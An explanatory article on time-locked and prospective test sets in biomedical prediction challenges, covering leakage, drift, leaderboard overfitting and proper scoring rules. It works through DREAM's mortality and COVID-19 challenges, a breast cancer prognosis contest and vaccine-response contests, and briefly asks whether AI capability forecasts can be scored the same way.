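# Time-locked test sets in prediction challenges, and whether AI capability forecasts can be scored the same way

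## What is a time-locked test set?

A time-locked test set is test data that someone gathers, measures or settles only after the entries to a prediction challenge are final. A prediction challenge is a scientific contest in which many teams try to predict the same thing and an outside group scores their answers. *OpenChallenges* (Chung, Chai and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 2,000 of them in biomedicine. The organizers usually hold the answers while the teams are at work, but in some challenges they close the entries before obtaining the data that will decide the ranking. Nobody can then fit a model to the answers, on purpose or by accident, because the answers do not exist yet. "Time-locked test set" is a description rather than an established term, and biomedical researchers more often write of "prospective" data or validation.

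### The self-assessment trap

People who build a predictor and test it themselves tend to find that it is good. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) named this problem in *The self‐assessment trap*. In their field, computational systems biology, which models the workings of cells, journals and referees require anyone with a new method to compare it with existing ones, so researchers end up testing their own methods. Norel and colleagues surveyed 57 papers that made such comparisons. The researchers' own method came out best in "an unreasonable majority of cases", and none of the papers presented a new method that was good but not the best.

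Much of this can happen without dishonesty. Most of the papers that reported a win used only one or two measures of performance, and when papers used more than two, most methods failed to win on all of them. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that favors their own method. *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, describes a series of conference talks on software for aligning short stretches of DNA. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second, so the blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best.

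Published papers make it hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from biased testing. Researchers whose new method loses to an old one may never write it up, so the winners would fill the journals even if every test were fair. The history of protein structure prediction is better evidence, because the field has used both kinds of test. According to *Toward better benchmarking* (Boutros, Margolin and colleagues, 2014), developers in the early 1980s checked their methods on proteins whose structures they could already see, and many came to believe that the problem was essentially solved. In 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction) tested the methods blind, and the results were very different.

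### The basic terms, with one example

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate, on the day it sends a heart-failure patient home, how likely that patient is to return within 30 days. It has the records of 10,000 past patients and knows which of them returned. A team uses 8,000 of these records as training data to fit a model that relates a patient's record to the outcome. The other 2,000 are test data, on which the model is used to estimate each patient's probability of returning without access to the outcome.

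The test data mainly serve to expose overfitting. A model with enough adjustable parameters can in effect memorize its training data and then do badly on new patients. It might assign a high risk of returning to the hospital to 71-year-old women discharged on a Tuesday, because the training data happened to contain two such women and both returned.

Leakage is a different fault, in which information about the answers reaches the model before it makes the prediction. For example, the records might include a field that clerks fill in only when a patient returns. A model that uses this field will do very well on all 2,000 test patients but will be useless on the day of discharge, when the field is still empty. Dividing the records at random into training and test sets does not help, because both sets contain the field.

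The data can also drift. Next year the hospital may adopt a new drug or change how it codes diagnoses, and its new patient records will then no longer resemble the training data. A test on old records can't detect such changes in advance.

If the hospital turns the problem into a public contest, it will probably add a leaderboard, a ranking that it updates while the contest runs. The feedback motivates teams, but each score also reveals a little about the test answers. A team that submits often enough can climb the ranking by keeping the entries that happen to suit those particular patients, which is called adaptive overfitting. Boutros and colleagues recommend scoring the leaderboard on cases that don't count toward the final ranking or, if there are too few patients for that, limiting the number of submissions.

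### How a DREAM challenge works

Several of the best-documented contests come from DREAM, the Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessments and Methods. Gustavo Stolovitzky, then at IBM and later a co-author of the self-assessment paper, founded it in 2006 with Andrea Califano of Columbia University. "Reverse engineering" here means working out a cell's wiring, such as which genes switch which others on, from measurements of the cell. Hardly anyone knew the true wiring, so few people could check the inferences. DIMACS, a research center for discrete mathematics, was a sponsor of DREAM's first workshop in September 2006 and has kept abstracts from it (DIMACS, 2006). In one of them, Joel Bader addressed this problem by proposing to test the methods on large experimental datasets before the experimenters released them.

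A first set of five challenges followed, with results to be disclosed at a conference in December 2007, according to Columbia University's *2nd Annual DREAM Conference* (2007). In the third round, 40 teams submitted 413 sets of predictions, and most teams did no better than chance, according to *Towards a rigorous assessment of systems biology models* (Prill, Marbach and colleagues, 2010). That result is sobering next to the 57 papers, none of which ranked its own method second, though the teams and tasks were different.

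DREAM is now a volunteer organization. Under DREAM Challenges' *DREAM Board Charter*, a board of at least five directors vets the challenges, oversees the scoring and elects a chair for a three-year term, and no single institution may hold a third of the seats. Sage Bionetworks, a nonprofit, has hosted the contests on its Synapse platform since 2013. Sage Bionetworks' *DREAM Challenges* reports more than 60 public challenges, with support from the US National Institutes of Health and others. In October 2026, DREAM's newsletter announced three more challenges, according to DREAM Challenges' *Past Issues of the DREAM Newsletter*.

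A typical challenge, as Boutros and colleagues describe it, starts with an unpublished dataset, which the organizers divide into three parts. They release the training part with answers. For the leaderboard and final test parts they release only the inputs, so teams can compute predictions but cannot check them against the answers themselves. During the open phase, teams repeatedly submit predictions for the leaderboard part, see their scores and revise. Each team then submits a small number of final predictions, perhaps one to five. The organizers score these on the final test part, check whether the differences between teams are larger than chance would produce, and publish the ranking. Afterwards they release the withheld data, the predictions and ideally the teams' code.

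*A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation* (Rafi, Nogina et al., 2024) describes the random promoter challenge of 2022, which followed this plan closely. A promoter is a stretch of DNA that governs how strongly a gene is switched on. The organizers put millions of random 80-letter DNA sequences into yeast, measured the resulting gene activity, and gave the teams 6,739,258 sequences with their measurements. The test set was another 71,103 sequences, measured in a separate and more precise experiment. The contest lasted 12 weeks. A leaderboard was open for roughly the second half, and each team could submit up to 20 times a week, or about 120 times in total. The leaderboard scores came from 13% of the test data, about 9,200 sequences, and teams saw only overall scores, not which sequences were used to calculate them. More than 110 teams took part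 in that phase, but only 28 submitted a final model. The organizers ranked those models on the remaining 87% or so of the test data.

Leaderboard scores therefore gave teams no direct feedback on the sequences that decided the contest. Rafi and colleagues also tested how stable the final ranking was by redrawing the test data at random 10,000 times and checking how the leading teams' ranks changed. Pavão, in *How to judge a competition*, likewise treats error bars and separate phases as ways to keep luck out of a ranking. But the 87% of the test data used for the final ranking came from the same experiment as the 13% used for the leaderboard, and the organizers already had the measurements while teams were still revising their entries. The test set was therefore hidden rather than time-locked, because the answers existed and the organizers withheld them from the entrants.

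Teams that submit lists of predictions need the inputs first, and nobody can supply the inputs for a patient who has not yet fallen ill. DREAM gets around this with an approach it calls "model to data", in which the team submits a working program and the organizers run it on data the team never handles. The original motives were privacy and the size of medical datasets. In *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud*, Ellrott, Buchanan and colleagues (2019) point out another benefit, which is that organizers can run the same stored program on data that appear later. The entry is frozen because the organizers hold the program and the team can no longer change it.

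### Grades of test data, and three clocks

Some test sets are more demanding than others. The weakest common test is the random split, in which the hospital's team shuffles its records and sets some aside. Because the team holds both parts, the test relies on its discipline in not using the set-aside records to build the model. Both parts also reflect the same clerks, machines and habits. Having an outside organizer keep the answers makes the team's discipline matter less, but doesn't remove these shared influences. Testing on data from another site removes some of them. DREAM's Digital Mammography challenge drew its main set of breast X-rays from Kaiser Permanente Washington and added others from elsewhere, including X-rays of about 69,000 patients from the Karolinska in Sweden.

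New measurements on old cases are stricter still. For example, a laboratory might thaw stored blood samples after the entries close and run a test that nobody had run on them. The strictest test sets use cases that arise only after the entries are frozen. DREAM's challenge on patient mortality, which scored models on later patients, belongs at this end of the scale. Boutros and colleagues note that organizers often save their most robust data, such as newly generated or prospective data, for the last round.

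The order is rough, since a hospital in another country may well be a harder test than next month's patients in the same ward. Time sets the last two grades apart, and it helps to distinguish when the case arose, when someone measured it, and when its outcome became known. The table gives each of these times relative to the day entries close.

| Test data | Case arose | Case measured | Outcome known |
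|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of one dataset | before | before | before |
| Existing data that organizers hide | before | before | before |
| Existing data from another site | before | before | before |
| New measurements on old cases | before | after | before or after |
| Cases that arise after the freeze | after | after | after |

A case, its outcome and its laboratory results can fall on different sides of the date when entries close. Suppose a contest closes on March 15. A patient went home on March 1, her 30-day outcome period ends on March 31, and the laboratory tests her stored blood sample in June. Her case predates the deadline, but her outcome and blood result come after it. The outcome date matters most for leakage, because no record made before March 15 can contain what happened on March 28. The case date matters most for drift. If every patient in a test set went home before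 the deadline, the set can be completely secret and still not show how the model will perform once the hospital changes its drugs. A claim that a test was "prospective" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the three dates fell after entries closed.

### Scoring a probability

The organizers also have to choose a score. *DREAMTools* (2016), a paper on software that reproduces DREAM's scoring, classifies more than half of the challenges up to then as yes-or-no questions. A common measure for these is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if two patients came back and three did not, there are six ways to pair a patient who came back with one who did not. If the model gave the patient who came back the higher risk in five of the six pairs, its AUROC is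 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. A model could halve every probability and keep the same AUROC, even though a doctor wants to know whether a patient's risk is 40% or 20%. The Brier score and the log score depend on the probabilities themselves. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the patient returns and 0.7² = 0.49 if she does not. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores −0.36 if the patient returns and −1.20 if she does not. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0 and it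 happens, the log score is minus infinity.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they truly believe. For the Brier score a few lines of algebra are enough to show it. Let *p* be the forecaster's real belief and *q* the number they state. By their own lights, the score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

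The forecaster has no control over the first term on the right. The second is the squared difference between the stated probability and the forecaster's belief, and it is zero only when the two are equal. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and states 0.7 expects a score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 or hedging to 0.5 raises the expected score to 0.25, and stating 1.0 raises it to 0.30.

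Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the contest used the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, the same person would expect a score of 0.42 from honestly forecasting 0.7 and 0.30 from falsely claiming certainty. Since lower is better, the rule would reward exaggeration.

### From patients to AI forecasts

These scores also work outside medicine. Suppose someone announces in January that AI will score 80% on a certain test by December. That claim can only turn out right or wrong, but if the forecaster attaches a probability, say 0.7, the Brier score applies as it did for the patient. The forecast is public, so it is frozen. The outcome is months away, so the test is time-locked in the way that matters most for leakage, unless the forecaster works at a laboratory that has already seen the result. Someone must also specify in advance which systems and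 test conditions count, so that the resolution, the ruling on the outcome, is not open to argument in December.

The harder difference to handle is that AI forecasts have fewer and less independent outcomes to be scored against. A hospital sends thousands of patients home in a year, and whether one returns has little to do with whether another does. Each year produces far fewer AI results worth forecasting, and a single strong new model may settle a dozen of them in the same week, all in the same direction. It is therefore unclear whether a forecast about AI can be graded as fairly as an entry in a DREAM challenge.

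## What happened when DREAM scored mortality models on later patients?

In September 2019 DREAM opened the EHR (electronic health record) DREAM Challenge, a contest to predict which patients of a large American hospital system would die within 180 days of their last visit. The contest ended on February 23, 2020. The organizers decided the final ranking by scoring the models on patients who had visited the hospital later than those in the training data. Nearly every model did worse on these patients than it had on the leaderboard, and the team that had led the leaderboard came about tenth.

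*Evaluation of crowdsourced mortality prediction models* (Bergquist, Schaffter and colleagues, 2024) reports 345 registered participants, who formed 25 teams from 10 countries. The team-by-team scores below come from Bergquist and colleagues' 2021 preprint, which is inconsistent in a few places. The 2024 journal article confirms the winning scores.

### The task

The records came from UW Medicine, the University of Washington's network of more than 300 clinics. They covered about ten years, 1.3 million patients and 22 million visits. For each test patient, a model had to score the risk of death within 180 days of the last visit from 0 to 1. The organizers counted a patient as positive if the hospital's records or Washington State's death records showed a death in that period. They chose death as the outcome partly because the state registry also covers people who die at home or in another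 hospital, though it would still miss some who died out of state.

Simple models can predict mortality well. *Ensuring patient privacy and accuracy of analytical methods to support evidence-based healthcare* (Bergquist, 2021) describes a pilot in which a graduate student built three of them without seeing the patient records. A model that used only age, gender and race had an AUROC of 0.693. Adding yes-or-no indicators for five common chronic diseases raised it to 0.861. A third model, which combined the demographic data with the 1,000 most common codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, reached 0.921.

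Many of the contest's models also relied on obvious signs. The leading teams' highest-weighted inputs included age, palliative care, chemotherapy and a code meaning "not for resuscitation". Bergquist and colleagues concede that a doctor could do little with such predictions. The contest is more informative about how scores change when the test patients come later.

### How the models traveled to the data

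The contest used DREAM's model-to-data approach. Each team packed its program into a container, a sealed software package with everything the program needs to run on another computer. The program had to train a model as well as make predictions, because the training would happen where the team could not watch. Teams could also start from a model they had already trained on other data, such as their own hospital's records.

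Teams first tested their containers on synthetic records, which describe invented patients in the same format as the real ones. The organizers of the EHR DREAM Challenge told entrants in a question-and-answer session that the synthetic data carried no information about the real patients' features, so it was useful only for finding bugs. A program that ran on the synthetic data and wrote a valid file of predictions would probably also run at the hospital. Teams could test up to five times a day and received the error messages.

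When a team submitted an actual entry, the organizers' system ran the container on the synthetic data again. If it passed, the system moved it to a UW Medicine server with no internet connection. The program trained there on real patients' data and wrote a risk score for each test patient, with a ten-hour limit for the whole job. The organizers compared the scores with the deaths and sent back the AUROC and a second measure for breaking ties. The team received neither error messages from the hospital server nor its trained model.

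The rules also limited adaptive overfitting. The leaderboard phase had three rounds, and each team could make three successful submissions per round, so a team saw scores for at most nine entries, compared with about 120 in the random promoter challenge. The leaderboard used 284,883 patients, of whom about 2,100 died, so a few lucky cases could not change a score much.

The arrangement made the work harder for the teams, who had to design models for data they had never seen. In the pilot, the student's programs failed repeatedly because the synthetic records differed from the real ones, and the student did not know how common the codes were or what some of them meant.

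### How the later test set formed

The hospital's database grew while the teams worked on their models. For the final test, the organizers gathered the records of 168,708 patients who had visited in 2019. Of these, 1.32%, or about 2,200, died within 180 days of their last visit. The teams had received no leaderboard feedback on this set.

The organizers then trained each final program on 942,381 patients from the original training data, after removing anyone who had moved into the new test set. The training data ended about six months before the final test period began. Bergquist's dissertation explains that the leaderboard's test patients came from those six months, which the organizers left out of the final scoring. The leaderboard had therefore tested programs on the period right after their training data, with no gap between the two.

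Most of the 2019 patients had been to the hospital before. The dataset sizes in the preprint suggest that only about 48,000 of the 168,708 were new to the database, and that roughly 84,000 had been among the leaderboard's test patients. This overlap would not have revealed the answers, because the models now had to predict whether patients who had survived until their 2019 visit would survive another 180 days.

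### The leaderboard's leader fell to about tenth

Fifteen teams submitted a working final model. The table gives the AUROC of the top five and of two others whose scores fell sharply. The last column comes from a second analysis after the contest, in which the organizers divided the data again without the six-month gap.

| Team | Leaderboard patients | Final test (2019 patients) | Re-split without the gap |
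|---|---|---|---|
| UW-biostat | 0.972 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| IvanBrugere | 0.968 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| ProActa | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.904 |
| AMbeRland | 0.942 | 0.897 | 0.929 |
| DMIS_EHR | 0.915 | 0.887 | 0.939 |
| AI4Life | 0.979 | 0.831 | 0.971 |
| moore | 0.955 | 0.771 | 0.947 |

AI4Life led the leaderboard with an AUROC of 0.979 but fell to 0.831 in the final test. UW-biostat, a team from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, fell only from 0.972 to 0.947 and won. Among pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, AI4Life's model gave the survivor the higher risk about 2% of the time on the leaderboard and about 17% of the time in the final test.

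The final top five had ranked 2nd, 3rd, 11th, 10th and 7th at the end of the leaderboard phase. The leaderboard was of some use, since its second and third teams finished first and second. But anyone who had used it to choose a single model for the hospital would have chosen AI4Life's, which finished outside the top five.

Bergquist and colleagues report an average fall in AUROC of 0.069, but the scores they list for the 15 teams give an average fall of 0.082. This is probably because they calculated the listed leaderboard scores afterwards, by running each team's final model on the leaderboard patients. Some teams had changed their models since their last leaderboard entry. They also report that UW-biostat had the smallest fall, but in the listed scores the team ultramangod671 had a smaller one, from 0.882 to 0.865. Neither discrepancy affects the main result.

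Chance can't explain AI4Life's fall either. The 95% confidence interval around its leaderboard score ran from 0.977 to 0.981. An interval like this accounts for luck in which patients were in the test set, but it assumes that future patients will resemble them. Even a very narrow interval therefore doesn't indicate how a model will score when the patients or the records change.

### Why drift explains the fall better than overfitting

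AI4Life might have tuned its program too closely to the leaderboard's patients, or the hospital's data might have changed in ways that hurt its model. Re-splitting the data helps tell these explanations apart. The organizers pooled all the data, including the 2019 patients, and divided them by date as they had the original leaderboard data. This gave them 1,067,084 patients for training and 273,597 for testing, with no six-month gap between the two groups. They then retrained and rescored the submitted programs.

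AI4Life's AUROC recovered to 0.971, the highest of any team. Team moore's program recovered from 0.771 to 0.947. Of the 12 programs with a re-split score, 10 did better than in the final test, though two improved by only 0.003. If AI4Life's design had worked only for the patients on the leaderboard, training it on more recent data should not have helped this much. Drift is a better explanation, because the program did well whenever its training data ran up to the test period and badly when the data ended six months earlier.

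The re-split has two flaws as an experiment. Its test set has about 105,000 more patients than the final one, and some of the extra patients had probably been used to score the leaderboard, so any overfitting to them would have raised the new scores too. The new test patients were also younger. About 20% were 65 or older, compared with 27% in the final test, and the models were generally less accurate on older patients. But an easier test should have helped every team, and three teams' scores (ProActa, ultramangod671 and chk) moved by less than 0.01. Overfitting may have contributed to AI4Life's fall, but drift probably accounts for most of it.

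It is harder to say what had drifted. In one example from Bergquist and colleagues, the share of patients with any recorded condition who had the code for a malignant tumor of the prostate fell from 19.5% in 2018 to 1.5% in 2019. Prostate cancer cannot have become thirteen times rarer in a year, and it is unlikely that a fifth of these patients, women included, ever had it. The way the hospital recorded or converted its diagnoses must have changed. A model that had learned to rely on that code would have received a different signal in 2019.

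The mix of patients also changed. First-time visitors made up 13.8% of the leaderboard data and 19.7% of the final test data. These patients have little history for a model to use, and AI4Life's model was less accurate on them. Bergquist and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for the model's fall in AUROC, but a rough calculation suggests that it explains only part of the fall. If the model ranked the additional 5.9% of patients at random, and they died at the same rate as everyone else, about 11% of the pairs used to compute the AUROC would include at least one of them. The model would get half of those pairs right, which would lower the AUROC by about 0.055, a little over a third of the actual fall. The effect could be larger if first-time visitors died more often than others.

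UW-biostat had prepared for drift. It gave recent patients more weight in training and relied most on the last six months of the training data. It tested its model on the 15% of labeled patients whose last visits were most recent, which was a small version of the final test. It also grouped detailed medical codes into broad categories of disease and drugs, reducing 1.2 million possible codes to 1,405 inputs. This grouping should help when a hospital switches from one code to a similar one, because both fall into the same category.

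These precautions probably helped, but a single winner is weak evidence for any one of them. IvanBrugere, which came second and lost only 0.030, had picked its inputs by randomly sampling the available codes.

The final ranking also doesn't settle which program a hospital should use. AI4Life's was slightly better when its training data were fresh, so a hospital that retrained every month might reasonably prefer it. UW-biostat's was much better when the data were half a year old, so a hospital that installed a model and left it alone for a year would do better with that one. The organizers' decision to leave a six-month gap therefore helped determine who won.

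### How DREAM handles near-ties

Two models with AUROCs of 0.842 and 0.839 might easily swap ranks on a different sample of patients. DREAM therefore checks whether a difference is stable before using it to rank models. As in the random promoter challenge, the organizers randomly resampled the test data 10,000 times and compared the two models' AUROCs on each resampled set.

From these comparisons, the organizers calculated *K*, which they call a Bayes factor. It is in effect the number of simulated sets on which model A beats model B, divided by the number on which B beats A. If A wins 9,500 times and B wins 500 times, *K* is 19. When *K* was below 19, they treated the two models as tied on AUROC and ranked them by their second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

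Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of all deaths that the model flags. The AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, and is a harsher measure when deaths are rare. With 1.32% of patients dying, random guessing would score about 0.013, and even a good model flags many people who survive. The winner's AUPRC was 0.487, according to the journal article by Bergquist and colleagues.

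This rule seems to explain AI4Life's place in the final order. Its AUROC of 0.831 was slightly below the 0.839 of a team called Georgetown - ESAC, but its AUPRC was 0.302 and Georgetown's was only 0.073. The preprint's results list puts AI4Life ninth, ahead of Georgetown, while the text puts it tenth, evidently because that ranking uses AUROC alone.

Such a rule keeps tiny differences from deciding prizes, but the threshold of 19 is a convention, and ties can make the ranking inconsistent. Model A may tie with B, and B with C, while A clearly beats C. If C has the best AUPRC and A the worst, the rule ranks C above B, B above A, and A above C.

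After the first round, Bergquist told entrants that the organizers' software had miscalculated the precision-recall curve, used for the second measure, in some unusual cases. The organizers switched to different software, rescored all the valid entries and published the old scores alongside the new ones.

### How prospective was the test?

The journal article describes the final test patients as "prospectively collected", but the same researchers' preprint also calls the evaluation "pseudo-prospective". The dates support the more cautious term. The patients' visits took place in 2019, and the contest ran until February 23, 2020. For patients last seen before late August 2019, the 180 days had also run out before the contest ended, so many of the answers existed while teams could still change their programs.

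This test set was closer to a hidden test set of late cases, and it did not meet the strict definition of a time-locked one. The teams had no practical way to exploit the difference, because the records stayed on the hospital's server and the leaderboard did not use them. The test could still detect drift, because its patients came later than those in the training data.

An early project plan for the EHR DREAM Challenge was stricter. Programs would have made predictions for all living patients who had visited in the previous month, and the organizers would then have waited six months to see who died. Entries would therefore have closed before any of the outcomes existed. The plan would also have avoided a weakness in the eventual contest, which had models predict death after a patient's "last visit." Nobody knows at the time that a visit will be a patient's last, so a doctor could pose that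 question only in hindsight.

All the patients also came from one hospital system, so a model could do well in the final test and still fail at a hospital with different patients or record-keeping. Bergquist and colleagues acknowledge this and hoped to add other hospitals later. The ten-hour limit and the lack of graphics processors, the chips normally used for deep learning, kept out larger models, which might have changed the ranking.

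Accuracy also differed between groups of patients, which a single AUROC does not show. All the models were more accurate on women than on men. Some, including UW-biostat's, were more accurate on White patients than on Black patients, while others, including AI4Life's, showed the opposite pattern. The researchers did not have the causes of death, which might have helped explain these differences.

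A later COVID-19 challenge reused much of the system, including the model-to-data approach, with regularly updated patient records. *A Continuously Benchmarked and Crowdsourced Challenge for Rapid Development and Evaluation* describes that challenge.

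## How far in the future are the test data of other challenges?

Organizers often describe their final test data as new, unseen or prospective, but they use these words for very different kinds of data. In five other biomedical contests, two from DREAM and three from elsewhere, the outcomes in the final test data ranged from deaths that had happened years earlier to infections that nobody had yet caught. Only one of the five had a test set in which the cases, measurements and outcomes all clearly came after entries closed. Its organizers used that set for an extra analysis, not for the contest's ranking.

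### COVID-19 patients, with new data every few weeks

The COVID-19 EHR DREAM Challenge began at UW Medicine in May 2020 and had two questions: which patients tested for COVID-19 would test positive, and which of those who tested positive as outpatients would be hospitalized within 21 days. As in the mortality challenge, teams sent in programs and the organizers ran them on the hospital's server. This time the organizers also updated the data every two to five weeks, according to *A Continuously Benchmarked and Crowdsourced Challenge for Rapid Development and Evaluation*.

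New data partly protect against adaptive overfitting, because a team that has tuned its program to one set of patients must then do well on others. The protection is stronger when more of the patients are new. The data for the first question grew from 9,100 patients to 89,600 over 30 weeks. The data for the second grew only from 1,700 to 2,200 over 18 weeks, so most of the patients in the last version were probably in the first version too.

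The best AUROC for predicting hospitalization was 0.982 on the first version of the data and 0.804 on later versions. The AUPRC, the stricter measure when few patients have the outcome, fell from 0.897 to 0.166. The organizers warn that the risk of overfitting was high because the first dataset was small and the top team submitted several times in the first four weeks. By January 2021 the hospital had records of 3,100 such patients, of whom 170 had entered the hospital within 21 days. At that rate, the first version would have held roughly 93 hospitalizations, with only some of them in the test portion. Some versions also contained duplicate records. If one copy of a patient's record was in the training data and another was in the test data, the program had already been trained on the answer, which may also have raised some scores.

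The leaderboard used patients who were already in the hospital's records, so it was a hidden test set that the organizers kept refreshing. After the contest, they retrained the programs on people who took a test between March 2 and July 28, 2020, and scored them on people who took one later. The best program for the first question had an AUROC of 0.776. The top ten programs did better on patients from the first seven weeks after the training period than on patients from the following four months.

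Scores were lowest in the middle period, from mid-September to mid-November, and partly recovered after that, so a model's accuracy need not fall steadily as its training data age. The organizers suggest that scores recovered because 5.7% of tests were positive in the last period, close to the 5.2% in the training data, while only 2.5% were positive in the middle one. The AUROC does not depend directly on the share of positives, so the cause would have to be a change in who was coming in for tests.

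The organizers then gathered one more set, of 12,870 patients who took a test between January 22 and March 19, 2021. By the dates they give, both parts of the contest had ended in December 2020. This test set was therefore fully time-locked, because the teams had submitted their programs before any of these patients took the test or had a resulting hospital stay. The best single program for predicting a positive test scored 0.699, and a combination of the top ten scored 0.714. The best score during the contest was 0.827, but it is not directly comparable with these scores because the programs in the later analysis had learned only from patients up to July.

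### What 16 hospitalizations do to a ranking

In that last set, 208 outpatients tested positive and only 16 of them entered the hospital within 21 days. The AUROC calculation pairs each of the 16 with each of the other 192, which gives 3,072 pairs, but each of the 16 appears in one sixteenth of them. If a program moves one of the 16 from the top of its risk list to the bottom, its AUROC falls by 1/16, or about 0.063. Moving that patient from the top to the middle lowers it by about 0.031.

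The best single program scored 0.772 on this question, and a combination of seven teams' programs scored 0.740. Moving one hospitalized patient halfway down the list would account for nearly all of the difference. The combination had the higher AUPRC, at 0.286 compared with 0.193 for the single program. One or two patients could also account for this difference, because a hospitalized patient in first place adds 1/16 to the AUPRC, while one in the middle of the list typically adds less than 0.01.

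A standard formula for the sampling error of an AUROC gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.91 for the score of 0.772. The organizers report an interval of 0.771 to 0.774, which seems to describe how precisely they averaged over many resamplings of the same patients. It greatly understates how much the score could change with different patients. The score of 0.699 on the first question is based on 278 positive tests, and the same formula gives it a margin of about 0.035 either way. The fall from 0.776 to 0.699 is therefore probably real, but the order of the hospitalization models could easily be due to chance. The mortality challenge did not have this problem, because its final test included about 2,200 deaths.

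### New measurements of old breast tumors

The Breast Cancer Prognosis Challenge, which DREAM and Sage Bionetworks ran in 2012, also ended with a test on what its organizers called newly generated data. *Systematic Analysis of Challenge-Driven Improvements in Molecular Prognostic Models for Breast Cancer* (Margolin 2013) describes the challenge. Teams predicted how long women with breast cancer would survive, using clinical facts such as age and tumor size together with molecular measurements of the tumor. The main dataset covered 1,981 women. In the main phase, teams trained on 1,000 of them, received leaderboard scores on another 500, and did not see results for the remaining 481 until the phase ended. Teams could submit as often as they liked and borrow one another's code, and they submitted more than 1,400 models.

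For the final round, each team could retrain up to five models on all 1,981 women. The organizers used data from 184 women treated in Oslo to score the 83 models that ran successfully. The score was the concordance index, a version of the AUROC for survival times. It is the chance that a model correctly predicts which of two randomly chosen patients will die first.

The laboratory work on the Oslo tumors was new, but the Norwegian Radium Hospital had collected the tumors between 1981 and 1999, 148 of the 184 before 1990. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that the Avon Foundation for Women paid for the molecular measurements and for collecting the matching clinical information. The women were followed for an average of 4,541 days, or more than 12 years. Only 27.7% were still alive when their records ended, so about 133 of the 184 had died.

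Teams submitted their final models by December 5, 2012, and the organizers posted the scores on January 21, 2013. Nearly all of the deaths must have happened before the entries closed, most of them probably years before. The women's families and doctors would have known the outcomes, but the entrants didn't, and they could have found out only by identifying individual Norwegian patients, which seems very unlikely.

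Even the measurements probably did not come after the final entries. The organizers reprocessed the training data in late September, partly to make them compatible with the Oslo data. This suggests that they already had some of the Oslo measurements about ten weeks before the deadline.

The Oslo test was still demanding, because a different team had collected the samples in a different country and for a different purpose. The winning model had a concordance index of 0.756. The best model from an earlier trial run by expert researchers scored 0.741, and two models that used only clinical facts scored about 0.70. Most models that had done well on the leaderboard also did well later. Leaderboard scores had a correlation of 0.90 with scores on the 481 held-back women, and the scores on those women had a correlation of 0.59 with the Oslo scores.

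So unlimited feedback did little visible damage here, whereas the COVID-19 organizers suspected that repeated submissions had inflated their best hospitalization score. The number of events may explain part of the difference. If the women in the leaderboard set died at the same rate as those in the rest of the dataset, about 220 of the 500 had died, so no single patient affected the scores much. The winning team had also built its model on patterns of gene activity it had found in several other cancer datasets, which left less room to fit the quirks of this one.

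The final scores were higher than those on the leaderboard. Margolin attributes this to the longer follow-up in Oslo, since the models were better at predicting the outcomes of women who survived a long time. A new test set can be easier than the old one, so a rising score doesn't prove that the models improved.

Margolin also reports a probability of about 5 in 10²⁸ that chance alone would separate the winner from the highest-ranked model by another team. That figure comes from 100 random subsamples, each containing 80% of the same 184 women. Because the subsamples overlap so much, the figure shows only that the winner's lead was stable within this group, and a different 184 women could have produced a different order.

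### Vaccine responses: each test cohort later joins the training data

The CMI-PB contests (Computational Models of Immunity to Pertussis Booster) are separate from DREAM. Researchers at the La Jolla Institute for Immunology and their partners give volunteers a whooping cough booster and take blood before the injection and up to 14 days after it. Entrants receive the measurements from before the injection and rank the volunteers by how strongly each will respond, for example by antibody level on day 14. The organizers score each ranking by its rank correlation with the true order. A perfect match scores 1, and guesswork scores around 0.

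Each round uses a new group of volunteers as the test and then adds them to the training data for the next.

| Round | Entrants | Training volunteers | Test volunteers | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | the project's own researchers | 60 | 36 | May 2022 |
| Second | invited teams | 96 | 21 | January 2024 |
| Third | open to the public | 117 | 54 | November 2024 (planned) |

In the first round, which was a rehearsal, the project's researchers adapted 24 models from published work on other vaccines, and the most successful used only the volunteer's age (Shinde, Soldevila and colleagues, 2024, *A multi-omics systems vaccinology resource to develop and test computational models*). The second round compared 49 models: 25 from entrants, 22 from the literature and two simple controls (Shinde, Willemsen and colleagues, 2025, *Putting computational models of immunity to the test*). The third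 round's results do not seem to have been published yet.

With only 21 test volunteers, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Twenty models reached that threshold when predicting how much a person's antibodies would rise. One of the controls, which used only each person's antibody level before the injection, tied for first place on this task with an entrant's model and a model from the literature. Only two models reached the threshold when predicting the change in monocytes, a type of white blood cell. At most 27 models attempted that task, so chance alone would make one or two look significant. No model reached the threshold when predicting the change in one gene's activity.

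With a new cohort each time, teams cannot keep tuning their models to the same test answers. However, the organizers also have no fixed test for comparing rounds, because the volunteers and laboratory methods change. In the first round, antibody levels before vaccination differed between the training and test groups because the researchers had moved the measurements to another site. The organizers had not expected such changes to be a problem. *A systems vaccinology resource to develop and test computational models of immunity* (Shinde, Soldevila and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of that round, adds that "instruments eventually break, reagents run out" and suppliers can go bankrupt.

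The second round's test set was probably hidden rather than time-locked. Its 21 volunteers belonged to a 2022 cohort, and the contest ended in January 2024. The organizers gave entrants the measurements from before vaccination and withheld the later ones, which most likely existed by then. They could ensure that the later measurements are made after entries close by keeping those blood samples frozen until then. But they would then measure the samples from before and after vaccination in separate laboratory runs, which might differ.

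### Protein structures that are not yet public

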